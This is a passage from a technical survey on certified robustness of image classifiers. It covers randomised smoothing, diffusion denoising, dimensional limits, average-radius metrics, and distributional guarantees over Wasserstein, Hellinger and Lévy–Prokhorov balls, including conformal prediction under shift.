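Larger networks seem to do better. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped up to 64 layers but not beyond. On the much smaller CIFAR-10, larger versions gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added generated images. With those images, a network of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports that enlarging an older 1-Lipschitz design from 2.6 to 41.3 million parameters raised its certified accuracy by 6 points.

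### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves the network alone and builds a new classifier around it. Let $f$ be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose when it receives $x+\eta$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

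Lecuyer's group first used this to prove robustness, and Li's group improved the bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the best possible one. Suppose $f$ chooses the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ keeps its answer for every perturbation smaller than

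$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$. Since $p_B$ can't exceed $1-p_A$, a simpler version of the radius formula is $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_A=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

A tighter bound on the runner-up's probability gives a larger radius. If no other class has a probability above 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.73. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can also certify an input whose top class has a probability below one half, which the simpler version can't. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.2, the radius is 0.18.

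The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier for a fixed perturbation $\delta$. We know only that $f$ assigns the top class to 90% of the noisy copies of $x$, and we want to know how small that share could be for the noisy copies of $x+\delta$. The share is smallest when $f$ assigns the top class to the points with the lowest ratio of new to old probability density as the centre of the noise moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$. This ratio depends only on a point's position along the direction of $\delta$, so the worst classifier divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with the top class on the side away from the perturbation.

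Only the noise along δ matters for this classifier, and it is one-dimensional with standard deviation σ. The top class gets 90% of the noisy copies, so the boundary must lie 1.28σ, or 0.64, from $x$. A perturbation of length 0.5 moves the centre of the noise to within 0.14 of the boundary, and the top class still gets 61% of the vote. At length 0.64 the centre reaches the boundary and the share falls to one half. Every other base classifier with the same 90% share at $x$ does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for all of them.

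The same argument shows that $R$ is the largest radius we can guarantee without knowing more about $f$, because a classifier with the flat boundary has the same probabilities and changes its answer beyond $R$. A real network's vote may well be robust at larger distances.

Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz method. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the base classifier gives some class under noise, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, as Cohen and colleagues note. The noise thus produces a function with a known constant whatever the base classifier looks like, so the base can be a very large network with any architecture. (Noise can also help guarantee average accuracy under distribution shift, but the certificates here are all pointwise.)

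### Sampling, abstention and cost

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate depends on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. They then run it on 100,000 new copies, count how often that class appears, and calculate a lower bound on $p_A$ that is correct with probability at least 99.9%. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the class and a radius; otherwise it abstains.

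Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the top class. The lower bound on $p_A$ is then about 0.897, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if $p_A$ were known to be exactly 0.9. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the top class, the share is the same but the radius is only about 0.56. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even when all 100,000 copies agree.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample leads the program to return a radius that is too large, not the share of attacks that succeed. Hu and colleagues consider this risk unacceptable where security is critical, and say that lowering it takes significantly more samples. That objection seems overstated, because in the example with 90,000 votes, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from about 0.632 to 0.628, with no extra samples. Cohen and colleagues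 also found that certified accuracy hardly depends on the failure probability.

Computation is a more serious problem. On 2019 hardware, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and one ImageNet image 110 seconds, while a Lipschitz certificate takes a single run of the network. Predicting without certifying a radius takes fewer noisy copies of the image. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

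A deployed system has to keep voting in this way because the certificate does not cover the base classifier's answer to a single clean image. An attacker may also be able to force abstentions, because just inside the certified radius the top class might have barely more than half of the probability, and a vote over 100 copies would then rarely be decisive.

The two-unit network illustrates the trade-off in choosing σ. It is correct whenever $x$ is between −1.5 and 1.5. At $x=0$ with σ = 0.5, 99.7% of noisy copies stay in this range, and the radius is 1.39, close to the true 1.5. With σ = 2, only 55% do, and the radius is 0.23. With σ = 2.5, the share is 45%, so the smoothed classifier is wrong at a point where the base classifier was right. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the general effect, in which narrow decision regions shrink and eventually vanish as σ grows. Too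 little noise also limits the radius, because of the ceiling at 3.8σ.

The proof compares two noise distributions of the same width, so it does not cover methods that choose σ separately for each input. With these methods, an attacker who moves the input would also change σ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case in which one such method returns a radius above 50, although a point well within that distance gets a different class.

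### Removing the noise before classifying

A smoothed classifier's accuracy depends on how accurate its base classifier is on noisy images. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it a distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. Ordinary networks are not trained on such images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images, which lowers its accuracy. Using the best σ for each radius, they certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0.

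In 2020, Salman's group put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem covers this combination because it allows any base classifier. As with a learned verifier, a poor denoiser leads to fewer or smaller certificates but not false ones.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and their training covers a whole range of noise levels. At step $t$ the model expects an image of the form $\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta$, where η has standard deviation 1 and $a_t$ is a known number. The procedure adds noise with standard deviation σ, finds the step at which

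$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}$$

multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$, and asks the model for its best estimate of the clean image. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, $a_t$ is 0.8. An unmodified classifier then labels the result.

A single denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence and took much less computation. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first estimate already uses all the information in the noisy image, and that further steps add new noise and make the denoiser guess at details.

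The table compares results on ImageNet, with clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Type of guarantee | Runs per certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | Probabilistic | 100,000 | 67 / 49 | 57 / 37 | 44 / 12 |
| Diffusion denoising, Carlini and colleagues | Probabilistic | 10,000 | 82.8 / 71.1 | 77.1 / 54.3 | 60.0 / 13.1 |
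| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | Deterministic | 1 | – | 41.0 / 22.4 | – |

Smoothing is far ahead at radius 1.0, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Carlini and colleagues used an off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier trained on extra data. Their advantage over earlier smoothing methods also disappears at large radii. At 3.0, the best earlier method in their comparison certified 23.4%. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images and Carlini and colleagues 1,000, so these figures have standard errors of up to about two points.

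Denoising makes smoothing even slower. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image for their ImageNet system on an A100 graphics card. If that is the time for each noisy copy, 10,000 copies would take over four hours.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the denoising. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model and reports better certified robustness than eight other methods. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to denoising in several steps. It confirms that extra steps make the result more random, and finds that voting over five denoised versions offsets this, raising certified accuracy but lowering clean accuracy.

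*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims instead to reduce the computation needed for certification. It calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification almost ten times as fast. It also reports certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations whose absolute pixel changes add up to at most 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Such a large improvement calls for caution. A linear approximation can be wrong away from the point where it was made, so the 81.0% figure is a certified accuracy only if the method also bounds that error.

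### High dimensions and the maximum norm

Smoothing is much weaker against maximum-norm perturbations. If each of $d$ pixel values can change by up to $r$, the image can move by a Euclidean distance of up to $r\sqrt d$. A Euclidean radius $R$ therefore guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10, where $\sqrt d$ is about 55, the radius of 0.64 becomes 2.9/255. For ImageNet, where $\sqrt d$ is about 388, it becomes 0.4/255, less than half a brightness step. Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet would take a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Since the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

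Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the largest maximum-norm radius that can be certified shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any noise, Gaussian or not, drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the pixel values. Raising each of the $d$ values by $r$ raises the sum by $rd$, but noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each value gives the sum a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$, so a change of around $\sigma/\sqrt d$ per value is enough to alter the vote. Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best possible in a broad family of distributions, while uniform noise over a box is worse.

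The result limits what smoothing can prove from the vote probabilities alone. It doesn't show that the smoothed classifier is vulnerable, since a real network doesn't just add up pixels. Larger images also tolerate more noise. Doubling an image's height and width gives four pixels for each original one, and averaging them halves the noise, so σ can double without hiding more of the content. This doubles the Euclidean radius, which cancels the growth in $\sqrt d$.

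*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that Euclidean radii also shrink with dimension, citing a bound with a factor of $5/\sqrt d$. But the bound multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the dimension cancels and the limit is about $5\sigma$ in any high dimension. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues, who found no such shrinkage for the Euclidean norm. The limit shrinks only if $\sigma$ has to fall as the dimension rises.

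### Why the average radius is a poor score

Since smoothing returns a radius for each image, many researchers have summarised a classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrong predictions and abstentions as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this average can be misleading. A classifier that always returns the same class has $p_A=1$ everywhere. With enough samples, its certified radius on images of that class can be made arbitrarily large, and so can its average over all images, even though it gets every other class wrong.

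The number of samples can even change the ranking. For two equally common classes and σ = 1, Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one whose $p_A$ is 0.9 for the correct class on every image. With 50 samples per image, the constant classifier scores higher, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 samples it scores lower, 0.750 to 0.756. With 200 it scores higher again, 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead with any larger number, although it is right on only half of the images and the other classifier is right on all of them.

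This happens because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises steeply near 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average as raising $p_A$ from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 on a hard image adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with higher average radii than plain training on noisy images did worse than plain training on hard images. They then dropped the hard images from training and gave the easy ones more weight, which achieved the highest average radius yet reported on CIFAR-10.

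Sun and colleagues examined ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised the base classifier and claimed a new best result. Seven based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of $p_A$ over the test set. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii also avoids the average's worst problem, which is that a very large radius on one image can make up for errors on others.

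## Guarantees over a set of shifted distributions

The company that sells its road-sign classifier in a snowy region needs a distributional guarantee, which bounds accuracy over all the photographs that cars will take there. The ambiguity set is the set of distributions that such a guarantee covers. With $\mathcal U$ for the ambiguity set and $L$ for the loss, the worst-case risk of a model with weights θ is

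$$R(\mathcal U)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the network's highest error rate on any distribution in the set.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the idea of optimizing for the worst case over a set of distributions to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined by these alone includes many implausible ones. In the 2010s researchers therefore began to use balls, which contain every distribution within some distance of the observed data. A larger radius makes the guarantee more cautious. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes for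 one kind of ball, a radius of zero gives the ordinary average over the data, and a large enough radius allows all the probability to fall on the single worst input.

### Moving data and reweighting it

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of mass and measures how far, on average, we have to move the mass to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')\big]$$

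Here $d$ is a distance between data points, and π is a plan that pairs the mass of $P$ with the mass of $Q$. The minimum is over all such plans.

Suppose a classifier is correct on four test points that lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 from its decision boundary, and that a point counts as an error once it reaches the boundary. If each point can move by up to 0.1, only the nearest one can reach the boundary, and the worst-case error is 25%. Suppose instead that the points can move by up to 0.1 on average. Each point carries a quarter of the mass, so moving the first to the boundary uses 0.025 of this budget and moving the second uses 0.05. Moving the whole third point would take 0.125, so the remaining 0.025 is enough to move a fifth of it. A point can be split this way because it stands for many similar inputs, some of which can move while the others stay. The worst-case error is therefore 25% +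 25% + 5% = 55%.

The first of these calculations is the one used for pointwise robustness. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, proves that giving every point its own budget is equivalent to using a ball in the $W_\infty$ distance, which measures the largest movement instead of the average one. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore also a distributional guarantee, but only for shifts in which no image moves further than ε. The $W_1$ ball of the same radius contains all of these shifts and others, because it limits only the average movement.

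Pointwise certificates still give some protection against an average budget. If the average movement is 0.1, at most a fifth of the mass can move by 0.5 or more. Half of the points in the example are robust to any movement smaller than 0.5, so the error is at most 50% + 20% = 70%. This bound is looser than the true maximum of 55%, but we can compute it from certified accuracies alone.

Another family of distances compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same input. With $p$ and $q$ for the probability densities of $P$ and $Q$, three common members are

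$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{q}{p}\Big],\qquad \chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{q}{p}-1\Big)^2\Big],\qquad H^2(P,Q)=1-\int\!\sqrt{p\,q}$$

The KL and χ² divergences are infinite if $Q$ gives any weight to inputs that $P$ never produces. Balls based on them therefore contain only reweighted versions of the existing data. In the example, the classifier is right on all four points, so the worst-case error is 0% at every radius, however close the points are to the boundary.

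Reweighting inputs can raise the error of a classifier that already makes mistakes. If its error is 10%, the smallest shift that doubles it gives every misclassified input twice its original weight and slightly reduces the weight of every other input. The shifted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.044 and a χ² divergence of 0.11 from the original.

The Hellinger distance $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and stays finite when new inputs appear. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, show that mixing a share $s$ of entirely new data into $P$ gives a distance of

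$$H=\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-s}}$$

A radius of 0.1 therefore allows about 2% of the data to be new. The new data can be anything, so the worst-case error in the four-point example becomes about 2%.

Another review, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), sorts such divergences by this property. It uses "popping" for a scenario that has zero probability in the original distribution but positive probability in the worst case. Popping can lead to strange results. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared worst-case distributions of demand in an inventory problem. With Burg entropy, which is the KL divergence with $P$ and $Q$ swapped, the worst case had gaps and lost its symmetry. The worst case in a Wasserstein ball looked much more plausible.

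The suitable distance depends on the shift. A new camera that tints every photograph slightly red might produce no image that the old camera could have taken. The Hellinger distance is then 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is small. If instead 2% of the photographs show something entirely unfamiliar and the rest are unchanged, the Hellinger distance is only 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance could be large because that 2% may have to be moved far.

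### Sets made of named groups

An ambiguity set can also consist of mixtures of predefined groups. Suppose a road-sign classifier has an error of 4% by day and 30% at night, and 5% of the test photographs were taken at night. Its average error is 5.3%. If the share of night photographs could rise to 20%, the error could rise to 9.2%. If any mixture is possible, the worst case is only night photographs, with an error of 30%. The error of a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, so when any mixture is allowed, the worst one puts all its weight on the group with the highest error.

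Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses this fact in training. It minimises the largest group loss instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$. The set is easy to explain to a user and needs no distance or radius, but it covers only changes in the mix of groups. A classifier that does well by day and at night could still fail on snowy nights if nobody made these a separate group. The error on rare groups is also hard to measure precisely. With 50 night photographs, the 30% error has a standard error of about 6.5 points. A large network can also fit every training image in every group, so the largest training loss is near zero and the method has little left to reduce.

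### Bounds from a Lipschitz constant

The simplest certificate for a Wasserstein ball uses the loss's Lipschitz constant. If moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Kd$, then moving the data by $\varepsilon$ on average changes the average loss by at most $K\varepsilon$. As with single inputs, the constant we can compute for an ordinary deep network is usually far too large.

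Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose taking the constant from neural network verifiers. This would connect work on adversarial perturbations with work on distribution shift, but the proof of their main bound is wrong. They assume covariate shift, which means that the label depends on the input in the same way before and after the shift. When an input moves from $x$ to $x'$, its label should therefore follow the rule at $x'$, but the proof keeps using the label from $x$.

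A constant predictor shows that this mistake makes the bound false. Suppose 90% of inputs are at 0.4 with label 0, 10% are at 0.6 with label 1, and the predictor always outputs 0. Its error is 10% and its Lipschitz constant is zero, so according to the bound no covariate shift can raise the error. But if the shift moves every input to 0.6, every label is 1 and the error is 100%. The Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions is only 0.18. The bound would be correct if each input kept its label as it moved, or if the paper added a term for how quickly the labels change with the input.

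Chu's method needs no Lipschitz constant, so it works for discontinuous losses, including the error rate. It starts from the largest rise in the loss that each data point allows within a given distance. For the lower bound, each point uses only its own share of the budget. In the four-point example, this moves all of the first point to the boundary, half of the second, a fifth of the third and a tenth of the fourth, for an error of 45%. For the upper bound, Chu treats every point as if it were as vulnerable as the weakest one, which gives 100% here. The true value is 55%. A single point close to the boundary is enough to make the upper bound this loose, but the method can do much better with smoother losses, and Chu reports tighter results than Lipschitz bounds on a regression task.

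### Randomising the input

Smoothing avoids the problem of the Lipschitz constant for whole distributions much as it does for single inputs. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, replace each image with one randomly altered copy and classify that copy. There is no vote, so a prediction takes a single run of the network. The guarantee concerns the average accuracy of this randomised classifier. If the shifted distribution is within a Wasserstein distance ε of the original, the two accuracies differ by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$, and for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

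$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\mathrm{erf}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)$$

The function erf rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument increases from 0. With σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, $\psi$ is 0.0995, so a classifier with 85% accuracy under noise keeps at least 75% accuracy after the shift.

The proof pairs original images with shifted ones so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Random noise turns each image in a pair into a cloud of altered copies. The network must treat the overlapping parts of the two clouds the same way, so its accuracy on the two images can differ by at most the share that doesn't overlap. For two Gaussian clouds a distance $d$ apart, that share is exactly $\psi(d)$. The proof then averages this bound over all pairs. Because $\psi$ is concave, the average of $\psi(d)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance, which is at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

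In the four-point example, noise lowers accuracy on the original points but improves worst-case accuracy under shift. Suppose the boundary is flat and σ = 0.5. The randomised classifier is then right about 76% of the time on the original points, compared with 100% without noise. For an average movement of 0.1, $\psi$ is 8 percentage points, so the randomised classifier's accuracy is guaranteed to stay above 68%, while the accuracy of the classifier without noise could fall to 45%.

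Kumar and colleagues can measure distance in the parameters of an image transformation instead of in pixels. For colour shifts, three parameters control the red, green and blue channels. Raising a parameter by 1 doubles its channel's values, and the image is then rescaled to its usual range. An average distance of 0.2 could mean that one channel in every image becomes 15% stronger. That would be a large change in pixel values but a small step in the three-dimensional parameter space, so the noise can be wide without hiding what the image shows.

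They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network:

- For hue, they rotate the colours of each image by a random angle. Any two images that differ only in hue then have identical clouds, $\psi$ is zero, and the best model has a certified accuracy of 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.
- For colour balance, they keep one of the three channels at random and erase the others. Rescaling removes any change in that channel's strength, so the certificate again holds for shifts of any size, at 87.1%.
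- For brightness and saturation, they use uniform noise between 0 and $a$ in each of two parameters, which gives $\psi(\varepsilon)=\min(\varepsilon/a,1)$. The certified accuracy falls as the shift grows. With $a=12$, one of the settings they used, an average distance of 1.2 costs up to 10 points.

The hue and colour figures are high because the randomisation removes the information that the shift would change. This works well for CIFAR-10, where shape is usually enough to recognise an object, but it would be a poor choice for road signs or traffic lights, whose colours carry meaning. The Gaussian version for colour can have nearly the same effect. Kumar and colleagues used σ = 10 in one comparison, and noise that strong usually leaves one channel hundreds of times brighter than the others.

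These certificates also take little compute. Kumar and colleagues needed about 100,000 noisy samples and 25 seconds to certify accuracy over the whole distribution with 99.9% confidence, while pointwise smoothing uses about as many samples for one image. The same theorem covers attacks on pixels if the average Euclidean size of the perturbations across images is at most ε. An attacker can then leave robust images unchanged and make larger perturbations to fragile ones, as in the four-point example.

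The bound applies in both directions between the original and shifted distributions, so it also limits how well people can protect their photographs by adding small perturbations meant to stop a model from learning anything useful from them. If the perturbations are small on average, a randomised model that is accurate on the altered photographs must have similar accuracy on the originals. In the experiments, the randomised models resisted this protection, but their overall accuracy was much lower.

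The main limitation is which shifts the guarantee covers. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between two examples to infinity if their labels differ or if the chosen transformation can't turn one image into the other. If even a few photographs in the new region contain fog, the distance between the distributions is infinite and the hue certificate no longer applies. If we know that at most 1% contain fog, we can account for them by subtracting one more percentage point from the guaranteed accuracy. The label rule also requires class frequencies to stay the same. Kumar and colleagues call this covariate shift, but it differs from the usual definition, in which the label depends on the shifted input. They acknowledge that weather shifts would need a better distance.

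### Using only the error rate

Weber and colleagues certify a finished model without adding noise or looking inside it. They need only an upper limit on the loss and its mean and variance on the original distribution. For the error rate, the mean fixes the variance, so one number is enough. If the original error is $e_P$, the error $e_Q$ on any distribution within a Hellinger distance ρ satisfies

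$$e_Q\;\le\; e_P+2C_\rho\sqrt{e_P(1-e_P)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e_P),\qquad C_\rho=(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$$

This holds as long as $\rho^2\le 1-\sqrt{e_P}$. For an error of 10% and a distance of 0.1, the three terms are 10%, 8.4% and 1.6%, so the error can rise to at most 20%.

The formula has a simple geometric meaning. Weber and colleagues represent each distribution by the square root of its density, which is a unit vector. Two distributions at Hellinger distance $\rho$ are separated by an angle whose cosine is $1-\rho^2$. A classifier with error $e$ corresponds to an angle whose squared sine is $e$, which is 18.4° for an error of 10%. A shift of Hellinger distance 0.1 can increase this angle by up to 8.1°, to 26.5°, which corresponds to an error of 20%. The bound is exact for the error rate because a distribution in the ball reaches it, in this example by roughly doubling the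 weight of every misclassified input.

The table gives the bound for two classifiers, along with two ways to picture each distance.

| Hellinger distance | Share of entirely new data | Class balance, starting from 50/50 | Bound if the original error is 1% | Bound if the original error is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 57/43 | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 64/36 | 5.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 77/23 | 14.0% | 32.4% |
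| 0.3 | 17.2% | 88/12 | 25.4% | 46.4% |

The bound can be far too loose if we know what kind of shift to expect. Suppose only the class balance changes, from 50/50 to 64/36, and the original error is 10%. In the worst case, all the mistakes are in the class that becomes more common, so that class has an error of 20% and the overall error rises to 0.64 × 20% = 12.8%. The certificate gives 20% because the same ball also contains distributions that put more weight on the misclassified images in both classes. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap and saw it when they generated 100,000 random class balances for CIFAR-10 and for Yelp reviews, some with classes that the model had never seen. The measured errors stayed well within the bounds, partly because random balances are unlikely to be the worst ones.

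Their largest test used ImageNet and EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, and they describe the result as the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind at that scale. A non-vacuous bound is easy to achieve here, because the formula gives a value below 100% for any classifier with an error below 100%, whatever its size, if the distance is small enough. The real advance is that the method can run on large models, because it treats the network as a black box. All the experimental bounds hold with 99% probability, because the error is estimated from a finite test set.

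In the training data for the Colored MNIST test, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and in the new data the colours are reversed. The classifier learns to separate the two groups by colour alone. Weber and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in different proportions and found that the certificates were quite tight. For a classifier with no errors on the original data, the bound equals the share of new data that the distance allows. This classifier fails on almost all of the new data, so its actual error is close to the bound. The test is close to the worst case by construction, and most other shifts would leave a wider gap between the bound and the actual error.

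### Prediction sets under shift

Conformal prediction makes any classifier return a set of possible labels instead of a single label, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. Each image in a calibration set of, say, 1,000 labelled images gets a score for how badly the model's output fits the true label. The 90th percentile of these scores, with a small correction, becomes the threshold. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is below the threshold. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This rate is an average over all images, so coverage may be much lower for a particular group.

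*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the guarantee to Lévy–Prokhorov balls, in which a share ρ of the probability mass can move anywhere and the rest can move by at most ε. In the four-point example, with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 5%, the worst-case error is 25% + 5% = 30%. Setting ρ to zero gives the $W_\infty$ ball, and setting ε to zero gives a total variation ball, where a share ρ of the data can change arbitrarily and the rest stays the same.

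The two numbers have separate effects on a prediction set. Suppose 2% of scores can change arbitrarily and the rest can rise by up to ε. Raising the threshold by ε accounts for the bounded increases, which makes the sets larger. The arbitrary changes can lower coverage by up to two percentage points, so to keep 90% we have to start from the 92nd percentile. If more than 10% of the data could change arbitrarily, no finite threshold would guarantee 90% coverage, and the set would have to include every label.

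The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration images, about one set in fifty would give coverage below 88% even without shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens the Lévy–Prokhorov result so that it holds with high probability for the user's particular calibration set.

Prediction sets built for the worst-case shift can be too large to be useful. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, bound the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance between the scores before and after the shift, and train the model to reduce this distance. Across six datasets, this lowered the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. A user who needs the full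 90% coverage might still prefer the larger sets. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) bounds a coverage gap by the Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, which is easier to handle than a separate distance for the labels at every input.

### Choosing the radius

Most of these guarantees cover only shifts within a chosen radius, and nobody knows how far future data will be from today's. If the true shift is larger, the certificate remains correct but doesn't apply. A radius large enough to cover the likely shifts may give a bound too weak to use.

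The radius can serve two purposes, and more data reduces the radius needed for only one of them, which is to allow for the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. Chu gives a radius for this purpose that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of data points and $n$ the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, this factor is 0.9965, so using the whole training set instead of a single image would reduce the radius by less than half a percent. This is probably too pessimistic, because real images fill only a small part of that space. Chu's radius also gives a ball that contains the true distribution, while most users need only a bound on the true loss. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which covers audits of fairness between groups, uses a theorem by Le and Malick under which a radius proportional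 to $1/\sqrt{N}$ is enough for such a bound, given certain conditions on the models.

The second job is to allow for a real change in the world, and we cannot determine from old data how large that change will be. Once unlabelled data from the new setting are available, we could in principle estimate the distance, at least for covariate shift. But Weber and colleagues write that estimating the Hellinger distance in practice remains largely an open problem, and they leave it to future work. Gokavarapu and colleagues likewise assume that someone supplies a valid radius.

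One reply is to publish the bound for every radius, so that users can start from the error they can tolerate and find the largest shift that keeps the bound below it. Weber et al. and Kumar et al. both plot their results against distance. Suppose a hospital can tolerate an error of 30% from a model whose error is now 10%. Weber et al.'s formula gives a bound of 30% at a Hellinger distance of about 0.18, which corresponds to the class balance moving from 50/50 to 75/25. A doctor may be able to judge whether the class balance could change that much, even if they can't interpret a Hellinger distance. The comparison is only a guide, though, because other shifts of the same size are much harder to picture.

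Narrower sets also make the radius easier to estimate. If only the class frequencies change, the Hellinger distance depends on those frequencies alone, and Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift can estimate them from a classifier's predictions on unlabelled data. The distance in Kumar and colleagues' colour certificate depends on three parameters per image, so an engineer could measure how much they vary between cameras or times of day. Past variation gives a reason to prefer one radius to another, though it doesn't limit future variation. However, the guarantee then depends on the shift being of the assumed kind, which unlabelled data can't fully confirm.

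## Principled adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training often produces robust networks but does not guarantee their robustness. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derived a similar procedure from the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of distributions. Their procedure guarantees a degree of robustness to distribution shift, but the proof requires a smooth loss and works best for small shifts.

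### From a radius to a penalty

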